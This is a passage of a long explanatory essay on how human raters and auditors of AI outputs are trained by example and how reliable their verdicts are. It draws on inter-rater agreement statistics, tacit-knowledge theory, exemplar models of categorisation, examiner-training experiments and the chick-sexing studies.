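# Can people learn to evaluate AI systems from examples? How reliable the judgement of raters and auditors trained this way is

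## Who judges AI systems and how they are taught to judge

People judge the work of AI systems at nearly every stage of making and using them. Some compare two chatbot answers and mark the better one. Others check an AI-written tax memo, or examine a whole system and report on it to a regulator or a buyer. Much of what separates competent work from poor work is hard to write down, so organisations often train these people by example, which means showing them work that someone has already judged, with or without an explanation. People trained this way may still disagree with one another, or they may agree and be wrong.

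### Raters, graders and auditors

Anyone who judges an AI system or its outputs is an evaluator, but the job varies a good deal.

A rater scores or compares individual outputs, often many per hour. In *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025), 64 raters assessed the feedback that AI models gave on short stories, many of which the researchers had deliberately damaged, for instance by swapping two sentences or deleting one. A rater read the story, wrote their own comment, then read the model's feedback and answered multiple-choice questions about it, such as whether following it would fix the story's biggest problem. The median item took 82 seconds. Companies run this kind of work on a far larger scale. OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*), and Google has thousands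 of raters for its search and AI results (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*). *Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026) describes the better-paid end of this workforce as including laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

A grader has professional knowledge and judges a longer piece of AI work, such as a report or a program. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, includes an example. A client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. The AI agent correctly answers that either date keeps her eligible for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It doesn't mention that her eligibility runs out around the end of August 2027, which matters a great deal if the sale is delayed. A grader who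 checks only what is on the page will pass this answer, because noticing the omission requires knowing what a competent adviser would have added.

An auditor examines a whole AI system, or the organisation running it, and reports on it to others. Suppose a school authority wants to buy an AI tutor that its maker describes as safe for pupils. An auditor would read the maker's test records, rerun a sample of the tests, ask how staff handle complaints, and tell the authority whether the evidence supports that description. Those records will include verdicts by raters and graders, so the auditor will repeat their mistakes unless the audit checks for them.

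### What depends on their verdicts

Raters' judgements shape AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those comparisons, and the main model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters consistently make the same mistake, the main model can therefore learn to produce the outputs they wrongly prefer. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that human judgements also go into fine-tuning data, training data for AI judges, and the quality scores developers use to compare models.

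Those comparisons can depend on who did the scoring. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models. Some raters were harsher than others, and one kept largely to the middle of the scale. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. The reanalysis used a statistical model in which each score depends on the summary's quality, the strictness of the criterion, the rater's severity and the rater's habits in using the scale. Once these effects were separated, two models trained on human feedback moved above both T5 and the human-written summaries, so a developer choosing the top-scoring model would have made a different choice. Nobody has an independent measure of how good the summaries were, so the corrected order may not be the true one either.

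Benchmark scores depend on human judgement even when a machine does the scoring. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, uses an AI grader, and physicians' labels are used to check how accurate such a grader is. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026) packages 6,853 of these labelled items, all on maternal, child and reproductive health, so that anyone can test an AI judge before using it to score a benchmark. The physicians' judgement thus indirectly shapes the scores of answers they never saw. Developers use such evaluations to decide whether a system is ready to release, and *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* is addressed to builders who are unsure whether they can trust their own evaluations for that decision.

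### Forms of teaching

Raters usually start with written instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. The researchers also screened applicants by how often the applicants agreed with them, with 75% as a soft cut-off. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024) collected 227 sets of guidelines for human raters from language-technology papers and found defects in 77% of them, most often a vague task definition or a rating scale whose points were not clearly explained.

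Annotated examples show the learner a piece of work, its verdict and, in the better versions, the reasons for it. In *MedMeta* (2026), people studied examples with the correct score and a highlighted justification before scoring AI-written medical conclusions from 0 to 5.

Paired examples put two pieces of work side by side to make the difference between them clear. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student who has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. One tutor tells the student to substitute 2 and check. The other says that x is 5 and gives the full derivation. Both tutors are accurate, so the contrast isolates what makes the second one bad at teaching.

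Practice with feedback means that learners judge examples themselves and then find out how they did. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes what usually happens when someone joins a project midway. The newcomer labels a few documents that already have agreed labels, and if the match is poor, the project either retrains the newcomer or, preferably, repairs the guidelines. Learners may be told only whether a verdict was right (outcome feedback) or also why (explanatory feedback).

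Working beside an expert is the least formal method. The learner watches an experienced evaluator handle real cases, asks questions, and takes on more of the work over time. This suits auditors better than raters, because an audit lasts long enough for someone to learn on it. InstructGPT's raters had a small part of this in a chat room where they could ask questions.

Projects tend to mix these methods. Hazra and colleagues recruited three groups to check the test items in a benchmark of AI tutors for mathematics, physics and chemistry. Undergraduates checked that the student questions made scientific sense, doctoral students with teaching experience checked that each dialogue showed the intended teaching failure, and crowd workers repeated that second check in simplified form. All three groups read guidelines defining 11 categories of risk and studied three worked examples for each category: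 one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline, each with the correct label and the reasoning behind it. They then labelled a pilot batch alone (30 items, or 15 for the crowd workers) and discussed their disagreements as a group. The crowd workers did this through a shared document in which a moderator replied. To continue, participants had to match at least 80% of the reference labels on the pilot batch and get 8 of 10 items right on a separate test.

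That is careful work by the standards of the field, but it cannot show which part of the training helped, because no group went without it. Of the 33 crowd workers who took the test, 24 passed, so the quality of the final labels may come partly from excluding those who failed.

It is hard to say how common such training is. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported annotator training for only 18.7% of the tasks and published guidelines for 34.1%. The researchers note that training may have taken place without being reported. Papers that used people to evaluate models reported less than papers that used them to build datasets.

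### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is how often evaluators give the same verdict. Accuracy is how often a verdict matches the truth or, where nobody knows the truth, the verdict the project treats as correct. Projects mostly report agreement because measuring it requires only a second evaluator.

Raw agreement flatters evaluators, since two people who accept most of what they see will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar correction for two raters, is

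κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Take two raters who each judge the same 100 outputs and each accept 70.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
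| A accepts | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| A rejects | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two raters both accept 65 of the 100 outputs and both reject 25, so they agree on 90 and pₒ is 0.90. By chance they would both accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the outputs and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.32 / 0.42, or about 0.76, which most project teams would be pleased with.

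Correcting for chance can sharply lower the agreement score when one verdict dominates. If each rater had accepted 95 of 100 outputs and they had agreed on 90, all of them acceptances, chance agreement would be 0.905 and kappa slightly below zero. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that some categories in their own data had high raw agreement but low or even negative corrected agreement because nearly every paper had the same label.

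Now suppose that 20 of the 65 outputs that both raters accepted contain an error that neither noticed, and that all their other joint verdicts are right. They are then jointly right on 45 acceptances and 25 rejections, or 70 outputs. Exactly one of them is right on each of the 10 disputed outputs, which adds an average of five correct verdicts per rater and makes each about 75% accurate. If all 65 acceptances had been correct, each rater would have been about 95% accurate, but the table and its kappa of 0.76 would have been the same. The raters accepted 20 of the 45 defective outputs on which they agreed.

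Agreement also depends on the question, even among the same people with the same training. Rashkin and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that handles more than two raters. Alpha was 0.95 when raters said whether a piece of feedback was praise or a suggestion, but 0.15 when they said whether they agreed with a model's assessment that a story needed no changes. Low agreement on the second question may reflect differences in taste rather than poor judgement. The calibration phase of *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, allows for such differences by aiming for shared criteria, including criteria for calling a case underdetermined, rather than forcing a single answer on ambiguous cases.

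Workplace guidance is often more direct. Microsoft's *Apply evaluation rubrics for consistent scoring* recommends aiming for at least 80% of scores within one point of each other, and holding more calibration training when agreement falls below that. Training towards such a target will make evaluators' scores more alike, but it will make them more accurate only if evaluators converge towards the correct scores.

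### Where reference scores come from

A reference score is the verdict that a project treats as correct when it trains or tests an evaluator. Most reference scores come from a few experts. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had two people label each item independently, discuss their differences, and bring in a third person when they could not agree. Doing this for 41 papers cost about €6,300 in staff time. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, also uses adjudicated verdicts from two physicians, who had agreed on 75.6% of items (kappa 0.51). Other projects take their reference from professional practice. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), the reference answers come from specialists' replies to real consultations, and 11 clinicians then checked that the benchmark reproduced those replies faithfully and safely. That check guards against copying errors more than against mistakes in the specialists'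 original replies. For InstructGPT, OpenAI openly used its own researchers' preferences as the reference.

Adjudication is meant to remove slips and misreadings through discussion, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues expect the resulting labels to be closer to the truth than any one person's. That seems right, but only for outputs on which the raters disagree. *Thomson* (2026) also recommends a first batch full of edge cases and a neutral expert to settle deadlocks, so that the more stubborn annotator does not prevail, but these procedures work on disagreements too. In the example above, an adjudicator would see the 10 disputed outputs but not the 20 shared errors. Even if the adjudicator settled all 10 correctly, the reference set would be right on only 80 of the 100 outputs. A new rater who judged every output correctly would then match it 80% of the time, barely enough to reach a pass mark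 like the one in *SafeTutors*, while one who had picked up the original pair's blind spot but was otherwise right would score 100%.

Reference scores can also be flawed before anyone compares them. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites experimental evidence that people who see a machine's assessment first tend to go along with it, even when it is wrong. Having experts grade first avoids this, but the essay warns that their criteria shift as they grade, partly depending on which outputs they happen to see. Sometimes no human makes the judgement. Cox reports that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

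When a group of evaluators shares an error, only information from outside the group can reveal it. Tax law sets the condo seller's deadline regardless of what graders think, and Rashkin and colleagues knew which sentences they had swapped. Planted errors provide a firm reference, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Much of what evaluators judge, such as whether an explanation is helpful or a risk is acceptable, can't be checked against an outside fact. In those cases, expert consensus is the best reference available.

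People who design this training disagree about which part of it teaches judgement. Some think learners absorb judgement from examples, because experts know more than they can put into words. Others think judgement can be written down as criteria. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that a need for extra training is a sign that the guidelines left something out. A third group thinks people develop judgement only by committing to their own verdicts and having their mistakes corrected.

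## The view that judging quality is learned from examples

An experienced evaluator can often tell that a piece of work is poor well before they can say why. A novice who is given only the expert's reasons may still pass work that the expert would fail. People who think judgement is learned from examples argue that these reasons are a partial account, given after the fact, of what the expert learned from years of cases, and that the novice has to learn it the same way. This argument is much older than the rating of chatbot answers, and most of the evidence for and against it concerns scientists and school examiners.

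### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the idea its usual name, tacit knowledge. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how, and may ride well even if their theory of it is wrong. Polanyi (1962) argued in *Tacit Knowing* that recognition is the same kind of skill. We know a friend's face at a glance, yet almost any description we could give of it would fit millions of other people. The British police of the time built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, and even then they treated the composite picture as only one clue among others.

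Polanyi's explanation rests on a difference between attending to something and relying on it. Someone reading an essay attends to whether the argument works, while relying on many particulars, such as the order of the points, an odd choice of word or a missing qualification, most of which they never consider separately. Polanyi thought that people cannot attend to a particular and rely on it at the same time. For example, a batter who looks at the bat misses the ball, and a word loses its meaning when someone repeats it twenty times while attending to its sound. If evaluators work like this, a form that makes them score details one by one could make their overall verdict worse. But Polanyi also thought that taking a whole apart deepens a person's understanding of it, provided they put it back together.

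Polanyi also cited some experimental evidence. In a study by Lazarus and McCleary, people saw a series of nonsense syllables, and an electric shock followed some of them. They soon began to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables these were, they named the wrong ones. So people can learn to sort cases correctly from the cases alone and still be unable to say what they are going by. Polanyi admitted that such experiments covered only a narrow part of what he was describing. Judging a tax memo is very different from recognising nonsense syllables, and the shock gave people a reliable signal about every case, which evaluators of AI rarely have.

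Polanyi argues in *Tacit Knowing* that when a teacher points at an instance and names it, the learner has to work out which of its features matter. A learner who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher could not tell them. He gives the examples of medical students, who can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but cannot use that knowledge until they have learned to apply it at the bedside, and taxonomists, who become expert in classifying insects only after many years of practice. Both practise under a teacher's guidance. A sheet of labelled examples also names instances, but without that guidance the learner has to guess which features matter.

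Polanyi's earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), describes apprenticeship as the ideal setting for such learning. By watching and imitating a master, the apprentice unconsciously absorbs the rules of the craft, including some that the master does not know they follow. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reprints the passage where he concludes, "To learn by example is to submit to authority." The apprentice has to imitate somewhat uncritically, because anyone who insists on a justification for each move will miss the ones that have no stated justification. This is a problem for anyone training evaluators, because an apprentice who copies uncritically will also copy the master's errors, and since neither of them can state the rule they are following, they are not well placed to notice when it is wrong.

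In the same book, Polanyi argues against relying on written criteria alone. Someone applying a rule has to recognise that the case in front of them is an instance of what the rule describes, and Polanyi held that this recognition is a skill for which nobody can give complete rules. Examiners run into this problem in practice. *Tools for the trade* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002) quotes an examiner of history at GCSE, the exams that sixteen-year-olds sit in England, whose mark scheme gave more credit for explanation than for description. The examiner asked "what exactly constitutes explanation rather than description?" and thought that the answer became clear only when examiners met to discuss it. A further rule to separate the two would also contain words that need interpreting.

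How much this proves depends on what Polanyi meant by saying that we cannot tell what we know. *Tacit Knowledge*, a background paper from the London School of Economics, distinguishes a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, people can follow rules without knowing them, though someone else might work the rules out. On the strong reading, nobody could ever state them. The paper argues that Polanyi shifts between the two, impressing readers with the strong claim and falling back on the weak one when challenged. He wrote that connoisseurship survives in science only where nobody has replaced it with "a measurable grading", which sounds like the weak reading.

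The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected to the strong version of this view in 1968. He argued that if a person knows how to do something, there must be an answer to the question of how one does it, and that a computer program that reproduced the performance would provide that answer. LSE replies that a machine could reach the same results by other means, just as quartz and mechanical watches tell the same time with different mechanisms.

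The weak reading, that experts cannot yet state the criteria they use, is enough to justify training people with examples, because trainees cannot yet learn those criteria from a manual. But it doesn't show that examples are the only way to teach, because it leaves open that a patient enough investigator could eventually write the criteria down.

### What the laser builders needed

In *The TEA Set*, the British sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied scientists who were trying to copy a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 but kept it classified until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins chose this laser because so few laboratories were involved that he could interview people from all of them about recent events,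 and because nobody could dispute who had succeeded, since the laser either worked or didn't.

Collins reported the pattern most fully in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. No scientist managed to build the laser from written sources alone, published or not, and none succeeded with help from a go-between who had not built one. Even scientists in contact with someone who had a working laser were likely to fail unless the contact was prolonged, and some failed anyway. They could not tell whether they had acquired the necessary knowledge until they switched the device on. Collins later recalled that he had never heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote the 1974 paper, and that a referee pointed out the connection to Polanyi.

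In Collins's second major case, Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire, meaning how slowly a vibrating piece of it loses energy. Collins (2000) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that about twenty years passed before anyone in the West repeated the result. He attributes part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge and emphasises that scientists needed personal contact partly to trust one another's measurements. Collins (2001) lists biological procedures, veterinary surgery and the development of nuclear weapons as other fields where researchers have found tacit knowledge.

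These cases support a narrower claim than "skill cannot be written down". A visitor to a working laboratory might pick up an ordinary fact that the published papers left out but the next one could include. The visitor's later success would look the same whether they had learned such a fact or a skill that cannot be written down. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, questions some of the empirical examples and what Collins concludes from them. Building a laser is also different from judging quality, because a builder who has misunderstood something ends up with a laser that does not work, whereas a rater who has misunderstood what makes a medical answer safe can keep giving confident scores for months.

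Collins's own theory raises a further difficulty for organisations that train people with a file of examples. He asks what someone must know to use the symbol x in algebra. They must know that it means the same in chalk as in print and on any day of the week, that a capital X may or may not be a different quantity, that x can stand for anything but must stand for the same thing throughout an equation, and so on. The longer the list grows, the more it resembles a record of every use of x so far, and he says such a record is no guide at all to the next use. He thinks people learn these things as they learn a language. Nearly fifty years later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he still described science as more a matter of "learning a language or culture" than of passing on pieces of information.

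On this account, people learn to judge quality through long exposure to those who already have the skill, which auditors may get but raters rarely do. Anyone defending training from a file of annotated examples would have to argue instead that people can learn the standard from the finished work alone.

### Standards carried by candidates' work

Alison Wolf, a British education researcher, came closer to this view in *Competence Based Assessment* (1995). As Greatorex and colleagues summarise her, she argued that examples of candidates' work matter particularly in assessment because they illustrate the standard in a way that descriptions do not. She also thought that assessors become consistent through discussion in close networks, and noted that there was little research on what examples contribute.

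Many English examinations, for example, use a mark scheme that divides the marks into bands and describes the typical work in each. The examiner finds the description that fits an answer best, then chooses a mark within that band. An answer doesn't have to meet every part of the description, because strengths in one area can make up for weaknesses in another. If one band's description includes "some supporting evidence" and the next band's includes "well-chosen supporting evidence", two careful examiners could interpret those words quite differently while both following the scheme. Once they have seen an essay that the chief examiner placed at the bottom of the higher band, they can compare the next essay with it.

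Assessment researchers connected Wolf's recommendations with the theory of communities of practice, which holds that people learn a trade by joining a group that practises it and gradually coming to share the group's understanding of what counts as good. For examiners, that would mean discussing real scripts until everyone sees them in much the same way. Some evidence for this comes from a university examination in communication and media, where Barrett found that one examiner made unusually few marking errors. That examiner had also set the test and was a senior lecturer on the course. Barrett attributed the accuracy to a sense of ownership, but someone who sets a test and teaches the course also knows better than anyone what the answers should contain, and we can't tell from one examiner which of these mattered.

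### How examples could teach without a rule

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky's exemplar model, developed in the 1980s, shows how someone could judge a new case from examples without first extracting a rule. In this model, learners store the individual cases they have seen, with their labels. They compare a new case with every case in memory, and each remembered case counts towards its own label, with more weight the more similar it is to the new one.

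Similarity falls off with distance according to the formula

similarity = exp(−c·d)

where d is how far apart the two cases seem to the learner, and c is how sharply the learner distinguishes between cases. The chance of calling the new case good is the total similarity to the good examples divided by the total similarity to all the examples:

P(good) = Σ exp(−c·d) over good examples / Σ exp(−c·d) over all examples

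For example, a rater who has seen five chatbot answers, three labelled good and two labelled bad, now has to judge a sixth. With c = 1, the sum is as follows.

| Remembered example | Distance from the new answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.368 |
| Good | 2 | 0.135 |
| Good | 3 | 0.050 |
| Bad | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| Bad | 3 | 0.050 |

The good examples add up to 0.553 and the bad ones to 0.656, so the chance that the rater judges the new answer good is 0.553 / 1.209, or 46%. The rater has seen more good answers than bad, but one bad answer is so close to the new one that it outweighs all three good answers combined. One more good example, also at a distance of 0.5, would have raised the good total to 1.160 and the chance to 64%.

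The rater and the sixth answer are the same in both versions, but changing the training set changes the likelier verdict. If people learn in a similar way, the choice of examples is part of the standard, even if whoever chose them didn't think of it that way. Two projects could use identical written guidelines, choose different examples in good faith, and end up with raters who disagree.

The result also depends on c. At c = 0 every example counts equally, however remote, so the original five examples give 60%, the proportion that were good. At c = 3 the nearest example dominates and the figure drops to 19%. An expert who has learned to notice fine differences may therefore reach a different verdict from a novice who remembers the same cases.

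The distance between two pieces of work also depends on how much attention a person gives to each feature, which Nosofsky's model represents with weights. If two medical answers are equally long and polished but one recommends a dangerous dose, they will seem almost identical to someone who looks mainly at the writing and very different to a pharmacist. An example alone does not show a learner which features should count, which is another form of Polanyi's gap between pointing and understanding.

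Psychologists have tested the model mostly on simple items, such as coloured patches and geometric shapes, for which they can measure distances fairly well, so it does not show that evaluators of complex work judge in this way. In rival accounts, people remember an average of each category or form a rule and note its exceptions. The model does show that learning from examples needs no hidden rule or special intuition. It also suggests that changing the examples should change the verdicts, which researchers can test.

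### The experiments with English examiners

Baird, Greatorex and Bell ran two experiments that come close to testing this, with examiners from two of England's exam boards. They used the mark of the Principal Examiner, the senior person responsible for an exam paper, as the reference score.

In the first study, English examiners all had the mark scheme and marked the same paper. One group received no example scripts, another received scripts from the middle of each band, and a third received scripts that had only just reached each band. The examples came with the Principal Examiner's marks and an explanation of them. Greatorex and colleagues report that the size of the examiners' errors did not differ significantly between the groups.

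The examples did affect severity, however, with the group that had mid-band scripts marking more harshly than the other two. Severity can change without accuracy changing because accuracy depends only on the size of the errors, while severity also depends on their direction. Suppose one examiner marks half the scripts two marks too high and the rest two marks too low, while another marks them all two marks too low. Both are wrong by two marks on average, so they are equally accurate, but the second is more severe because the first examiner's errors cancel out across a class.

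The exemplar model offers one explanation of why mid-band scripts might make examiners harsher. If one band runs from 6 to 10 marks and the next from 11 to 15, a script that deserves a 10 is closer to a mid-band example at 8 than to one at 13, so it stays in the lower band. With examples from the bottom of each band, at 6 and 11, the script is closer to the 11, and an examiner judging purely by resemblance would move it up. This fits the difference between the two groups that had examples. It doesn't explain why the mid-band group was also stricter than the examiners who had none, so there was probably another cause too.

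For people who train raters of AI outputs, the severity result is more worrying than the null result on accuracy. A similar shift in severity on a five-point safety scale could change how many outputs meet the threshold for release, and anyone who tracked only the average size of the raters' errors would miss it.

The second experiment tested the effect of discussion. Researchers divided forty-five history examiners into three groups after they had marked a small sample of scripts. One group attended a co-ordination meeting at which the Principal Examiner decided how to interpret the mark scheme. Another met and agreed on an interpretation through discussion, and also changed the mark scheme. The third had no meeting. All the examiners then marked a second sample, and agreement did not differ significantly between the groups. According to the abstract published by AQA, one of the boards involved,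 every examiner in this experiment received example scripts, so the experiment tested what meetings add to examples, not whether examples help. The abstract concludes that the two experiments cast doubt on how well the theory of communities of practice can predict reliable marking.

The examiners did not share that doubt. Greatorex and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the 45 examiners in the history experiment, and 35 replied. On a scale from 1 (not useful) to 7 (useful), they gave the mark scheme and the co-ordination meeting an average of 6.25 each, example scripts 5.40 and discussion with other examiners 5.17. Examiners who had no meeting complained that they felt isolated and had nobody to ask. Several found the example scripts hard to learn from unless someone explained the marks. Five wanted reasons for each level awarded, and three asked for notes on the scripts showing where and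 why the candidate had earned credit.

People are not very good at telling whether training has improved their marking, so the examiners' experience is not a strong reason to dismiss the two null results. AlphaPlus' *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review for England's exam regulator, found at least one study in which the markers who benefited from training disliked it, while those who did not benefit liked it. Meetings may well be worth holding for other reasons. Greatorex and colleagues mention confidence and the sense of belonging to a team, and AlphaPlus suggests that keeping teachers involved in the examination system justifies the social side of training better than any effect on reliability does.

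Still, the experiments are weaker evidence against learning from examples than they first appear. The history examiners had all marked another paper from the same qualification that summer, and many people who mark GCSEs also teach the subject, so they had already seen a great many scripts. Under the exemplar model, a handful of new examples would hardly change the judgement of someone who remembers thousands. Greatorex and colleagues similarly suggest that the examiners' existing shared practice, together with the mark scheme, was enough to produce consistent marking without a meeting. They also consider the possibility that these questions happened to draw answers unusually close to the descriptions in the mark scheme, which made them easy to place.

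They add that the marks were raw. In a live examination, boards would have monitored the examiners and adjusted the marks of those who were consistently harsh or generous. They warn against using the results to argue that co-ordination meetings are unnecessary, since meetings may matter more for new examiners or when a syllabus changes. With 45 people in three groups, the history experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

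Examiners may also make little use of examples even when they have them. AlphaPlus describes the marking of national English tests for fourteen-year-olds, where markers had a statement of what each question tested, notes on likely content, descriptions of each level and sample responses. They worked mainly from the level descriptions and checked the sample responses only occasionally. If that is common, an experiment that gives some markers examples may be comparing groups who mark in much the same way.

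### What happens with new examiners

Newcomers are a fairer test because they have few remembered cases to rely on. They are also more like many raters of AI outputs than a veteran history examiner is.

A later experiment recruited 24 examiners of A-level psychology, which students usually sit at eighteen. Half had marked other psychology papers, and half had been hired but had not yet marked anything. Everyone marked a first set of answers, some only a sentence or two long and others short factual essays. They then trained at home. They marked five answers to each question, opened a sealed envelope containing a senior examiner's marks and explanations to compare with their own, and marked five more. Half the examiners then attended a meeting to discuss the second batch, while the others opened another envelope. Finally, they all marked ten more answers to each question and discussed them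 with the senior examiner by telephone.

After this training, both new and experienced examiners gave marks closer to the senior examiner's on nearly every question. They also improved on a parallel set of questions they had not been trained on. This gives some support to the view that examples teach something general, because examiners who had only memorised verdicts would have improved little on new questions.

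The meeting added very little. It helped slightly on the two-mark questions, but on the essays the new examiners who had stayed at home improved more than those who had attended. On one four-mark question everybody got worse after training, and the new examiners who had gone to the meeting did particularly badly. Nobody knows why, but the training may have spread a misunderstanding of how to mark that question.

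The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Because the training combined judged examples with explanations and corrections of the examiners' own marks, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the examples. The two senior examiners who did the training, one for the short answers and one for the essays, also supplied the reference marks, so the gains show only that the trainees came to mark more like their trainers.

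Another experiment, on GCSE mathematics and physics, compared experienced examiners with graduates in those subjects who had never taught or examined. On the questions that were most complicated to mark, a co-ordination meeting improved the graduates' accuracy far more than the examiners', as Greatorex and colleagues had suspected it would for newcomers. This suggests that the null result in history was partly due to who took part. However, other forms of training might have helped the graduates just as much.

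The best evidence that the choice of examples matters comes from a test of spoken English. Xi and Mollaun worked with raters who spoke English and at least one Indian language. As AlphaPlus describes the study, one group had the regular training and another had a version with more sample recordings from native speakers of Indian languages. The second group's scoring was significantly better. This shows that raters can score more accurately when their examples include more of the kind of performance being scored, which is probably the most practical finding in this literature for someone building a training set for AI outputs. Both groups learned from examples, so the comparison can't show that examples work better than written criteria or no training.

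## The view that expert judgement can be written down

People who doubt that expertise can be put into words often cite chick sexing, which seems as likely as any skill to require learning from cases alone. Egg producers want to remove male chicks on the first day, about a month before visible signs such as the cock's comb appear. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent and looks for about half a second. The best sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and are right more than 98% of the time. Yet Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that they claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide.

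In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) used a sheet of written instructions to teach novices much of the visual part of chick sexing in about a minute.

### One minute of instruction

Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studied perception, looked on and off for almost two decades at a textbook figure that showed the genitals of male chicks in one column and of females in the other, but he could not work out the difference. Nearly all the psychologists he asked had failed too, even though they had correctly labelled examples, which is what many AI projects give their raters.

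The missing knowledge came from Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. The researchers asked him to circle the critical area in each picture, and he marked a pinhead-sized bump that sexers call the bead. The researchers compared the beads and noticed that the males' were convex and the females' flat or concave. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some sexers had already partly described the difference, calling males "round" and females "pointy". Carlson had known where to look, and outsiders put into words what he was seeing there. This fits the weak reading of Polanyi's claim about tacit knowledge, which holds that experts follow rules someone else could work out.

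In the experiment, 36 students and academics with no experience of chicks judged the sex of the chicks in 18 pictures. They knew that half were male, and they received no feedback. Half of the participants then read the instruction sheet, which explained how to find the bead. It described a male's bead as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's as flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Drawings illustrated each shape, so the sheet was not purely verbal. Everyone then judged the same pictures in a new order. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, also took the test.

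| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not (results for 16 people) | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | not retested |

Biederman and Shiffrar also compared how often novices and professionals got each picture right, and they thought this comparison mattered more than the rise in accuracy. Before the instruction, the correlation between the two groups was .21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Afterwards it was .82, higher than the .57 between two random halves of the professionals. The instructed novices now struggled with the same pictures as the professionals, which suggests that they were using much the same information.

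The novices had not become better sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from a study of rare and difficult types, which professionals rarely see. When the researchers weighted the results by how common each type is, the professionals' score rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. The researchers suspected that the rest of the professionals' shortfall was due to the still pictures, since a sexer with a live bird can press on the bead and watch its shape change. The novices never handled a chick, and the researchers thought it highly unlikely that the novices could have matched the professionals on the job.

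Using the same 18 pictures twice probably had little effect on the results, because the novices had no answers to memorise and the uninstructed group did not improve the second time. But the researchers had worked out the rule from the same pictures, so it may work less well on new ones. The two groups of novices also came from different universities, although they started at about the same level.

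The rule came from a man with 50 years' practice, so someone had to learn the slow way before anyone could write it down. The professionals had trained on live birds while experts checked their work. They estimated that they needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best, with much of the later time spent on rare types whose beads are hard to read. Biederman and Shiffrar thought sexers probably recognise these types by comparing them with remembered cases. They proposed an album of rare types with the critical features marked, which would combine a rule for ordinary birds with annotated examples of the rare ones.

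Horsey's explanation of why chick sexing is hard to learn also supports this view. He argues that we learn most categories without effort because our attention goes to the right features by itself, but that in chick sexing someone has to direct it. The exemplar model doesn't explain how attention reaches the right features either, and a sentence of instruction can direct it there. Researchers who teach written rules to AI users in experiments hope that instruction will help in a similar way.

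Chick sexing is a favourable case for this view, though, because one feature is enough to tell the sex of most birds, and a sexer who doubts a verdict can cut the bird open and check. A medical answer or a tax memo is good or bad for several reasons, and an expert might weigh them intuitively in a way that no list could reproduce.

### Formulas fitted to a judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied that possibility using the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the scores, which simply adding them up would miss.

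For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula of this kind:

predicted rating = w₁ × score 1 + w₂ × score 2 + … + w₁₁ × score 11

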